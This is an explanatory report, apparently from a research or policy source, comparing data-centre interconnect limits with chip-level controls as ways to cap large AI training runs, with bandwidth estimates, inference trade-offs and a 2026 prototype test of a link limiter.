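# Limiting large AI training through data centres or through chips

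## What is being limited, and the two places to limit it

Developers make a large AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised processors (chips) work through text, images and other data for weeks or months and adjust the model to fit the data. Governments that wanted to cap the size of such runs, or halt them, could restrict either the data centre or the chips. A facility-level measure restricts the building and its equipment but leaves the chips unchanged. For instance, a government could have the network links between groups of chips slowed and send inspectors to check that they stay slow. A chip-level control is a limit that the chip itself enforces. The chip's maker would put it into the circuits or the firmware (the low-level software that operates a device), so it would still apply if the chip were moved to another data centre.

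### Compute and the thresholds

Compute means the processing power that goes into training or running AI models. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Processing speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is often confusingly written "FLOPS". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, mentions 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling for a run and 10^20 FLOP per second as a figure for the capacity of a cluster. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would perform 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

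An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for AI work. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so a single H100 would need about 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need twelve days in theory and perhaps a month in practice, because real training never keeps every chip fully busy. A developer therefore has to make thousands of chips work as one machine, using the interconnect, the links that carry data between AI chips. A pod is a group of tightly linked chips that a limit separates from other groups.

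Lawmakers have already written FLOP totals into rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that this presumption is rebuttable. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The order also covered large clusters, defined by both their speed (10^20 operations per second) and their networking (more than 100 gigabits per second), which suggests that its drafters worried less about fast chips without fast links.

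*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives the usual reasons for regulating the amount of arithmetic used in training rather than what a model can do. Regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but people often learn of these only after a model is trained or even in use, whereas a developer can estimate the compute before starting. A high compute threshold also exempts almost everyone, because only a few companies can afford a run that crosses it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for.

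A compute threshold is a rough proxy, and it becomes less accurate over time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a model that would once have exceeded the threshold can end up below it. Ansari also found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none had set up an independent technical means of checking them. A threshold limits training only if someone can detect or prevent runs that exceed it, which is what the measures compared here are meant to do.

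Chips are a convenient place to limit large AI training because they are physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset across a border in minutes, but a chip has to be manufactured and can only be in one place at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and most of the leading ones come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Rules aimed at such a small share of chips need not affect the rest of computing.

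Finding the chips after their sale is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the total to particular facilities, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Inspectors can slow the links only in buildings they know about, so these numbers matter more for facility-level measures than for a limit inside the chip.

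### What one training step sends across the links

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training starts with random weights and improves them in small steps, often hundreds of thousands. To speed this up, developers use data-parallel training, in which they run many copies of the model side by side, each on its own chip or group of chips, and feed each copy different data.

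1. Every copy starts with identical weights and receives its own batch of data, say a few thousand passages of text.
2. Each copy predicts the next word at every point in its passages, and the chips measure how far the predictions are from the words that really follow.
3. Working backwards from those errors, the chips calculate a correction for each weight: which way to move it, and how strongly, to make the error smaller. The full set of corrections is the gradient.
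4. The copies exchange gradients over the interconnect, and the chips average them.
5. Every copy applies the same averaged correction. The weights are identical again, and the next step can begin.

In symbols, if w is the list of weights, g_1 to g_N are the gradients from N copies, and η is a small number that sets the step size, then

w_new = w_old − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

The chips cannot compute the sum in brackets until the links have delivered every copy's gradient. A gradient holds one correction for each of the model's weights, so with 100 billion weights and two bytes per correction, each copy has to send 200 gigabytes at every step. That would take more than three minutes over a link of one gigabyte per second, while the arithmetic of the step may take seconds, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

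If the developer skipped the exchange, each copy would learn only from its own data and the weights would drift apart. After a month, the developer would have a thousand mediocre models, each trained on no more than a thousandth of the data. Copies can also train alone for a while and combine their results only occasionally, and much of the later argument depends on how well that works. In standard training, though, the exchange happens at every step, so a slow link between pods severely slows the whole run.

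Running a finished model, called inference, has no such requirement, because the weights no longer change. Each user's question is answered by one copy of the model, and copies serving other users don't need the question or the answer. A single copy of a large model needs several chips with fast links between them, but those chips can all sit in the same pod. The text of questions and answers does cross the pod's boundary, but it takes only a few bytes per word. Pictures and video take more data, and Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a strict enough limit might permit text services but rule out image and video services.

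A limit on the links between pods is attractive because it restricts large training runs much more than most commercial use. But it leaves a gap, because developers increasingly get better results from a model by using more compute when it answers, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts, and chips confined to pods could still do that extra work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 FLOP in a model that uses more compute to answer.

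### The 2023 request and the fixed set

The idea of limiting the links between chips came out of American export policy. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. In the Federal Register notice *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau also asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in numbers large enough to train powerful general-purpose models. Chips with such a safeguard, which would be useful on a small scale but nearly useless on a large one, could then be exempt from the controls. This gave manufacturers a strong incentive to develop them, because they badly wanted to sell in the closed markets again.

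In the bureau's own example, a product might contain up to 256 AI chips with fast links among them, while communication with anything outside stayed below one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would prove that it belonged to the set with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key held in a tamper-proof component of its silicon. The bureau asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, timing and the demand for such products.

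A set of 256 H100s would take about fifteen months to perform 10^25 operations at theoretical full speed, and much longer in practice. That would be a serious handicap in a field where developers replace their models several times a year. In its comment on the rule, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that a cutting-edge general-purpose model needs thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips (CNAS 2024). But 256 faster chips would finish sooner, so a limit that counts chips needs revising with each generation.

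An early reply was *Secure, Governable Chips*, which the same think tank, CNAS, published in early January 2024. It treats the request as a sign of official interest in building rules into chips and urges manufacturers to start early. The bureau had extended its deadline for comments to 17 January, in the Federal Register notice *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). On 18 January the research organisation RAND published Gabriel Kulp and colleagues' *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle repeats the bureau's question almost word for word. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the team examined which goals of export policy such mechanisms could serve, how an attacker might defeat them and what protection might help.

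Kulp and colleagues discussed two mechanisms. One is the fixed set, a rule that chips may communicate at high speed only within a pre-set group. O'Gara and colleagues credit the RAND paper with introducing the concept. The name does seem to be RAND's, but the bureau's example had contained the main idea three months earlier. The other mechanism is offline licensing, in which a chip stops or slows once it has used up its authorised amount of use, until it receives a new licence from a regulator or the manufacturer. A fixed set limits how many chips can work together but not how long they run, while a licence limits how much work each chip does, regardless of which other chips it works with.

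In these first versions, the limit was built into the hardware that a customer would buy. Scher and Thiergart instead proposed enforcing it at the data centre, where specialised network equipment, physical inspections and security cameras could hold chips to pods of, for example, 128, with only slow communication outside each pod. Nobody would have to manufacture a new chip, and inspectors would not have to read the operator's code, which matters a great deal if the operator is a rival state. They thought this approach might be among the most effective options if governments needed to verify an agreement soon.

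Al Ramiah and colleagues then gave the distinction its clearest form. External limits belong to the facility: low-throughput cables, or physical separation between pods. These are fairly quick to install and need no new hardware, but they hold only as long as the facility is honest and somebody keeps checking. Intrinsic limits belong to the chip, as hard-coded caps on how many others it may connect to, or bandwidth caps in firmware or dedicated circuits. They would probably take years of development and the cooperation of manufacturers, and they should prove more robust once in place. (For the cables, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the bureau's 2023 request. The passage they cite has no cables in it; it describes a limit built into the product.)

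Al Ramiah and colleagues think one chip-level control could also be introduced quickly, because a firmware update could bring a weak version of offline licensing to existing chips within a year. They doubt that fixed sets of either kind will be useful for long. They point out that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across separate groups of chips, getting comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. If that holds for the largest models, a slow link between pods is no longer much of an obstacle, whether a cable or a circuit limits its speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that governments should use fixed sets only alongside measures that track or limit total compute.

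A government choosing between the data centre and the chip needs to know how fast it could apply each measure to most of the world's AI chips, and whose help it would need: data centre operators, the few companies that design and make the chips, or rival governments. It also needs to know how long each measure would keep working if owners tamper with it and as training methods come to need less communication.

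## Limiting the links between chips in a data centre

An AI data centre usually has several networks, and a limit that misses one of them achieves little. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes the common arrangement. A front-end network connects the data centre to the outside world and carries users' questions, the answers and administrators' commands. A back-end network connects the machines inside to one another. Part of the back-end network leads to storage for datasets and saved models, and the rest carries gradients and other intermediate results between AI chips. Some operators keep these networks physically separate, while others send several kinds of traffic through shared switches, in which case an inspector cannot tell what a cable carries from its position.

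The servers that hold the chips sit in racks, which are cabinets about as tall as a person. Data mostly travels over copper wires inside a rack, and over optical fibre beyond three to five metres. The edge of the rack is a convenient boundary for a pod, because an inspector can find and follow the cables that cross it. Intervening in the dense copper wiring inside is much harder. Cankaya expects that even reading the traffic there would require modified parts from a manufacturer and at least a year of preparation.

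### The physical measures

The crudest measure is to unplug cables. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended course of events in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligent AI until 2040, includes removing the whole back-end network, the usual route for gradients. But an operator could send the gradients through the front-end network instead, because it can be fast as well. On rough estimates, it can move about a terabyte per second in and out of a modern rack, compared with about four terabytes for the back-end network.

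An Alignment Forum essay, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, describes two ways to slow the links that remain. Governments could replace the links between racks, which carry about 400 GB/s, with copper connections that run at ordinary internet speeds of around 100 MB/s. Or they could put a simple device on each cable that limits traffic to a much lower rate, such as 100 KB/s. Nobody can reprogram a plain cable, but its top speed is hard to judge from the outside. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore want inspectors to monitor the supply of approved slow cables too, so that operators cannot secretly use faster ones.

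They themselves prefer special network equipment with a physical switch. In one position, a pod has a normal link of perhaps 400 Gb/s, and in the other it has 1 Mb/s (125 kilobytes per second). Inspectors and cameras can check the position of the switch. The switch also makes the limit easy to lift, either because large training runs have become safe or because a government has decided to break its promise.

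These measures slow only the links that inspectors know about. An operator could hide a radio transmitter in a pod, and even a fast 5G phone connection, at about 500 Mb/s, would be 500 times the proposed limit. Researchers have trained a small model, with a billion weights, over links of that speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The company Lucid Computing, which is developing its own link limit, would also have inspectors open the servers at the start and look for undeclared network parts.

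Cameras and unannounced visits are meant to catch people who reconnect a cable or flip the switch. They would also have to catch people who carry data by hand, because a pocket-sized drive can hold more data than a 1 Mb/s link moves in six months.

A limiter counts and delays bytes without reading them, so the operator can encrypt all the traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on AI risk, relies instead on network taps. These record the traffic so that a verifier can later recompute a sample and check whether the operator's declaration was true. Taps can reveal more than a limiter can, but the operator has to trust that the verifier's equipment won't leak model weights or users' data.

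### From gradients to a speed limit

Scher and Thiergart work through how slow the link has to be using the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. For most of the training, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 H100s, so Scher and Thiergart use a pod of 128 chips.

With two bytes for each weight, the gradient comes to about 812 GB. A training step took about 6.2 seconds, and each pod has to send and receive that much at every step:

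812 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

For inference, the pod only has to receive and send tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 of them, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one. Meta reported that 16 chips could take in about 5,000 tokens of users' text per second. Scaled up to 128 chips, that gives:

5,000 × (128 / 16) × 17 bits = 680,000 bits per second = 85 KB/s

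The model generates output more slowly than it processes input, so the answers need only about 17 KB/s in the other direction. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication as inference.

Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheater could close part of that gap by compressing each exchange a hundredfold and exchanging data a hundred times less often. Together these would cut traffic by a factor of 10,000, an estimate they base on published work on distributed training. Each pod would then have to move 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To slow even this run about a hundredfold, they propose a limit of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. Honest inference uses 85 KB/s, so the limit leaves it fairly little room.

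The same figures show which of the slower links would be slow enough.

| Link out of the pod | Time to send the full gradient (812 GB), needed every 6.2 seconds | Time to send the compressed update (8.12 GB), needed every 620 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s (the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 example) | 14 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 100 MB/s (slow copper) | 2.3 hours | 81 seconds |
| 1 MB/s | 9 days | 2.3 hours |
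| 125 KB/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 75 days | 18 hours |

All of these speeds are too slow for standard training. But the first two would barely slow the run that communicates less, because a pod can send its update in the background while it computes for the next 620 seconds. If the 10,000-fold saving is realistic, the speed limit in the bureau's original example was far too high, and restricting pods to ordinary slow cables wouldn't prevent large training runs either.

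Scher and Thiergart call their limit illustrative, and its weakest part is the estimate for inference. They multiplied a result from 16 chips by eight, but each chip may well do more work in a larger group. Hardware and software have also improved since. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that inference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, now runs at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips needs about 1.4 MB/s, eleven times the limit proposed in 2024.

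The bandwidth that training needs has not risen in the same way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a gradient of 1.34 TB and a step of ten seconds, which comes to 134 GB/s each way, almost the same as for Llama. Training then needs about 93,000 times as much bandwidth as inference. If a cheater can again cut this requirement by a factor of 10,000, a limit just loose enough for a group of chips fully busy with inference would slow the training run by a factor of only nine, while Scher and Thiergart wanted a factor of a hundred.

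Better compression of text could recover some of this. Scher and Thiergart think tokens would probably compress to less than one bit each. This looks optimistic, since even good language models need two or three bits per token to encode ordinary text, but three bits would still reduce 1.4 MB/s to about 270 KB/s. Larger models also help, because the gradient grows with the number of weights while the size of a token stays the same. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s, with a higher limit for operators who can show they need it. Their own example, at 11.5 Mb/s, would need a limit slightly above the default range.

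### Splitting a model across pods

Developers can also spread training over many pods without exchanging gradients for the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, they put the model's first few layers on one pod, the next few on another, and so on. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so the pods pass on activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token between two layers. In Llama 3.1 405B, the list for each token has 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, far more than the 17 bits needed to identify the token but far less than a gradient for the whole model.

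Scher and Thiergart check whether their limit would stop this. They imagine an operator who claims to be serving users from 128 pods of 128 H100s but is secretly training one enormously deep model through all of them. To favour the cheater, they assume a narrow model with only 5,000 numbers per token:

125 KB/s × 8 bits per byte / (5,000 × 16 bits) = 12.5 tokens per second

Even if the cheater compresses the activations a hundredfold, the run processes only 1,250 tokens per second, compared with about 2.6 million in Meta's training of Llama. At 1,250 tokens per second, processing the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used would take nearly 400 years. A 1 Mb/s limit therefore blocks this workaround, at least until someone finds a model design whose layers exchange much less data.

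Looser limits again make it possible to split a secret model across pods, so Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* adds a second obstacle. The design allows each pod 1 Gb/s, a thousand times as much as Scher and Thiergart allow, but pods can receive data only through a router that sends each request to a pod chosen at random. A pod with the first layers of a secret model therefore cannot send its activations specifically to the pod with the next layers. If one pod in 36 holds the right layers, the activations reach it on average once in 36 attempts, and each failed attempt uses up some of another pod's allowance. If the operator could choose which pods stand behind which router, it could put pods with identical layers behind the same router, so that any random choice would reach the right layers. To prevent this, Lucid Computing would have auditors shuffle the assignment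 regularly.

Lucid Computing estimates that these obstacles together would make training a model ten times the size of today's largest at least 350 times slower. The figure comes from an appendix that an AI model wrote, and it seems to rest on a peak speed for Nvidia's chips that applies only when they can skip half of the arithmetic. At the normal speed, the slowdown would be about half as large. That would still be a strong deterrent, but much of the slowdown comes from the size of the forbidden model. Training takes six to ten times as much memory as inference, so a model that large would have to be spread over dozens of pods that constantly exchange activations.

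Lucid Computing says in its appendix that even if a model can train inside one pod, the cap and the router would keep the run from using many pods efficiently. This is doubtful, because the compressed update in the table above would cross a 1 Gb/s link in about a minute, and since every pod needs the same averaged update, it hardly matters which pod the router picks first.

### Loading the model

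A limit of 1 Mb/s would also be impractical for honest operators. An operator has to load the model into a pod before the pod can answer questions, and loading 812 GB at 125 KB/s takes about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let each pod use its fast link occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model would load in about 16 seconds.

But in another 16 seconds the pod could send out everything it had learned since the last window. Without further checks, a cheater would get a complete exchange between pods every two days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a remedy in which the operator first copies the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, and the weights enter the pod once the verifier has confirmed that the pod may run this model. They also point out that loading a model only moves data into the pod, whereas training moves data both ways. The equipment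 could therefore keep the outgoing link slow while the incoming one is fast.

### How large a pod should be

Operators already divide very large clusters. *100,000 H100 Clusters*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a layout of four "islands" with fast links inside each and slower links between them. But each island would have about 25,000 chips, enough to train a leading model.

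The lower bound on a pod is the memory that a model needs. Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight takes 810 GB, and eight H100s have 640 GB between them, so it takes at least eleven. Spreading the model over more chips makes each of them more productive, which is why Scher and Thiergart go well beyond the minimum. (They note that governments could also choose tiny pods, of perhaps four chips, to stop people from running very large models at all.)

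The upper bound comes from what a pod can do alone. No limit on outside links affects training that stays inside the pod, so the operator of 128 H100s could simply let them run. Suppose that each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum and close to what Meta achieved. Then a year of uninterrupted training gives:

128 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

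This is about a sixth of the 10^25 FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as an initial ceiling. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would have taken such a pod 24 years. 128 was therefore a sensible number for 2024 hardware.

Nvidia now sells whole racks as one tightly linked unit. Its GB200 NVL72 has 72 chips, with a combined peak of about 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second at 16-bit precision and twice that at the 8-bit precision that some developers now use for training. Rack2Cloud's *The Training/Inference Split Is Now Hardware* reports that training a large model on the successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, takes roughly a quarter as many chips as before. The last row of the next table multiplies the 8-bit figure by four, on the assumption that this report is correct. All rows assume that the chips reach 40% of their peak.

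| Pod with no outside link | Operations per second | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s, 16-bit | 5.1 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.2 years |
| GB200 NVL72 rack, 16-bit | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 years |
| GB200 NVL72 rack, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 5.8 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 7 months |

A single Vera Rubin rack could thus pass the proposed ceiling in about seven months without sending data to any other rack. Memory would not prevent this, since even the older GB200 rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory, enough to train a model of roughly one trillion weights at 8 to 16 bytes per weight. If a government treats each rack as a pod, limits on the links between racks can no longer enforce a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, though they could still help enforce one of 10^26.

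Manufacturers are also making the tightly linked groups larger. According to Introl's *UALink and CXL 4.0*, Nvidia's linking technology could join at most 256 chips in the H100's generation and can join 576 in the next, while a rival open standard allows 1,024. A group of 576 GB200 chips would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 8-bit precision. Governments would do better to limit a pod's total speed than to define a pod as whatever the manufacturer has linked together or as a fixed number of chips.

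That conflicts with the lower bound. To stay at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year, a pod could have only about six Vera Rubin chips, with 1.7 TB of memory between them. Lucid Computing estimates that Anthropic's Fable, one of today's leading models, has six trillion weights, which take up 6 TB at one byte each. The speed of AI chips has grown faster than their memory, so a pod that can hold the largest models can now also do a lot of training.

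### Whether today's inference fits

A rack can at least hold the weights. Lucid Computing estimates that a GB200 rack holding a model of Fable's size still has about 7 TB of memory left for users' conversations. Many models need far less than a rack. For example, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a series on inference benchmarks, considers GLM-5, a large open-weight Chinese model, on one server with eight chips.

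Limiting the links between chips could slow a model's answers, because operators increasingly divide the work of answering between machines. A model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer token by token, which mostly takes fast memory. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) lists different hardware for the two stages, with machines from AMD or Amazon for reading and from Cerebras for writing. The operator then has to move the model's working record of the prompt, known as the KV cache, from one machine to the other. In Llama 3.1 405B, this record takes up about half a megabyte per token. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens that is 5 GB, which would take over eleven hours to move at 1 Mb/s and about 40 seconds at 1 Gb/s. Some newer models need only tens of kilobytes per token, but their users would still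 wait most of an hour at 1 Mb/s.

Both stages would therefore have to take place in the same pod. An operator with ordinary racks can arrange this by rewriting some software. It is harder with specialised equipment, such as the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 processors that Nvidia announced for inference. Rack2Cloud reports that several of these racks can work as a single engine, so limiting pods to one rack would split the engine. Inspectors could allow larger pods for such processors, which are designed to generate tokens quickly, but would first need to establish how well the processors can train models.

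Companies that sell network equipment say that inference also needs fast networks. Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* cites systems that look up documents while they answer and clouds that serve many customers at once. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) makes a similar case for AI agents. Both firms stand to gain from this claim, and their examples mostly involve text. A document of 100,000 tokens is only about 200 KB, which a 1 Mb/s link carries in under two seconds. A pod that serves hundreds of users at once would have to queue such documents, so users would wait longer at busy times.

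### What users would lose

Supporters of limits on training usually promise not to disrupt existing AI services. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current AI applications. Whether limits on links between chips would preserve that access depends on the link speed that governments choose.

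Estimates of the bandwidth needed for text inference vary widely. The Alignment Forum essay estimates about 20 KB/s per rack by dividing Google's monthly total of 480 trillion tokens among its chips. But that average includes chips that were training models or standing idle, and a rack serving users at full speed needs much more. With only 1 Mb/s, the 72 chips in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate could run at about 9% of their capacity, unless the operator compressed the text better.

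The total is also out of date. Madhavan gives totals of 480 trillion for May 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion for May 2026. On the same number of chips, that would raise the average to over 130 KB/s, above the essay's proposed limit of 100 KB/s. Google has bought many more chips since, so the real increase per rack is smaller, but a limit this tight would need frequent revision.

Images and video need more bandwidth. In a small trial by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s, more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Lucid Computing estimates that a whole rack reading mostly images needs 30 to 60 MB/s, and chose a limit of 1 Gb/s largely for that reason. Scher and Thiergart would rather keep the limit low and accept some loss of function. Models could take in images but reply only in text, or the operator could generate images and video in a few designated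 pods under closer supervision.

Lucid Computing's random router also has drawbacks. It usually sends the next message in a conversation to a pod that hasn't processed the earlier ones, so the operator has to resend the whole conversation and the new pod has to process it from the start. Agents could no longer search the web or run code from inside the pod, so a program outside would do this for them and return the results as a new request. Lucid Computing considers the change manageable for companies that offer standard text services, but much more disruptive for developers who debug interactively, install software as they go or adapt models to their own data.

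People who use many AI chips for something other than inference would lose the most. A university or a medium-sized company may want to train a harmless model on 500 chips, and some scientists run weather simulations on the same hardware. Governments could leave the fast links in place at certain sites, but they would then need another way to check what happens there.

The equipment itself would be cheap. Scher and Thiergart expect that manufacturers could adapt existing products with few changes. Cankaya estimates that network taps, which do more than limiters, would cost less than 0.01% of a data centre's cost for the links to the outside world and 0.2 to 1.5% for the optical links inside.

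## Tests of network limits on working hardware

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements of a link limit on a small working cluster. Aaron Scher, co-author of the 2024 proposal, supervised the project, so it was not an independent test of the idea.

### The 2026 prototype

The cluster had two servers, each with two A100s, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link (12.5 GB/s) connected the servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin treated each server as a pod and measured the traffic between them. A small program on each server read the network counters, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds. Single readings are noisy, so the researchers mostly used five-minute averages.

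As examples of forbidden training, they trained two small language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights, across both servers. They spread the weights over all four chips, which increased traffic because the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. For permitted work, they used separate models to answer text questions, generate images and generate five-second videos.

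Both training runs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers. Once the models had loaded, text, image and video generation all stayed below 1 MB/s. Text generation averaged about 10 KB/s, at least 200,000 times less than training. Image generation peaked near 700 KB/s. Video generation caused less traffic than image generation because the chips take a long time to compute each clip and send little while doing so.

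The figure for text is low partly because the model answered only one question every two seconds, while a commercial rack may serve hundreds of users at once. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for 72 modern chips running DeepSeek-R1, which is 140 times what they measured.

They then tried to get a training run past the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and only occasionally combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, but it carried 150 to 200 MB/s during each exchange, which easily set off an alarm with a threshold of 1 MB/s.

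### Megabits, megabytes and the right limit

The 2024 proposal was for a limit of one megabit per second (1 Mb/s). Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a hard limit of one megabyte per second (1 MB/s) for their cluster. This is eight times looser, because a byte is eight bits.

| Traffic or limit | In bytes per second | In megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, average | 2–3 GB | 16,000–24,000 |
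| DiLoCo, during an exchange | 150–200 MB | 1,200–1,600 |
| Hard limit suggested for the prototype | 1 MB | 8 |
| Image generation, peak | 700 KB | 5.6 |
| Limit proposed in 2024 | 125 KB | 1 |
| Text inference, average | 10 KB | 0.08 |

The image service fits under the newer limit but not the older one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's default range of 1 to 10 Mb/s includes both limits, so an operator at the strict end of the range would have to compress the images more or send them more slowly.

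A hard limit would slow heavy traffic rather than just report it, as an alarm does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude, from traffic figures for an unrestricted link, that a limit of 1 MB/s would keep the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. This is clearly right for standard training, whose 10 TB would take about 116 days to cross the link, compared with less than an hour and a half at 2 GB/s. But the 100 GB of the DiLoCo run would cross in 28 hours, which is only about a twentyfold slowdown. If the developer also compressed each exchange a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart assumed a cheater would, the remaining 1 GB would take 17 minutes, and the chips could keep computing in the meantime. The prototype detected a basic version of DiLoCo, but a limit of 1 MB/s might not slow a better version much.

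The alarm can miss short bursts that fall between two readings, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin added a second alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. That is an average of about 560 KB/s, so an image service that stayed at its peak rate for the whole hour would also set it off. A hard limit slows every burst, regardless of when readings are taken.

### What four chips cannot show

Production clusters differ from the prototype in ways that affect both sides of the comparison. The chips inside each prototype server exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, while better-equipped servers of the same generation reach about 600 GB/s. Commercial operators spread a model over dozens of chips and move users' KV caches between machines, which the prototype did not do. Developers also use many of their chips for experiments, and nobody has measured whether the network traffic from those experiments is more like that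 of training or inference.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. A model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour what worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference, and a link limit is meant to allow inference. The Alignment Forum essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers a developer who runs the attempts in monitored data centres with 95% of its computing power and secretly calculates the weight adjustments elsewhere with the other 5%.

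Developers would still need to send the new weights to the monitored pods regularly, which is a real obstacle. At one byte per weight, sending a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 into a pod at 1 MB/s takes nearly eight days. But developers can instead use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set. If that set is a thousandth of the model's size, sending it takes eleven minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither reinforcement learning nor LoRA, and they accept that link limits may not work against either.

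The prototype also assumed an honest operator. The measuring program ran on the operator's servers, so the operator could have changed the reported figures. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and suggest hardware that cryptographically authenticates the measurements as one remedy. The prototype monitored only the main network card and the connections inside each server, so it would miss traffic on a real data centre's other networks.

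### A limiter on the network card

Another remedy is to move the limiter off the server's main processor. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits each tray's network traffic. A tray is the drawer-like part of a rack that holds a few AI chips. Amodo used data processing units (DPUs), programmable network processors with their own memory. A DPU can count and delay traffic without relying on software on the server.

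Running the limiter on the DPU makes cheating harder for an operator who controls only the server. But the operator also owns the DPU, so the verifier would have to control its software and check that nobody had replaced or bypassed it. In racks such as the GB200 NVL72, the chips also have direct links to one another that don't pass through the DPU, so a limiter on each tray would not stop the whole rack from working as one pod.

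The cost in privacy is as low as with a plain cap. The extra effort goes into securing the device.

### Taps that record the traffic

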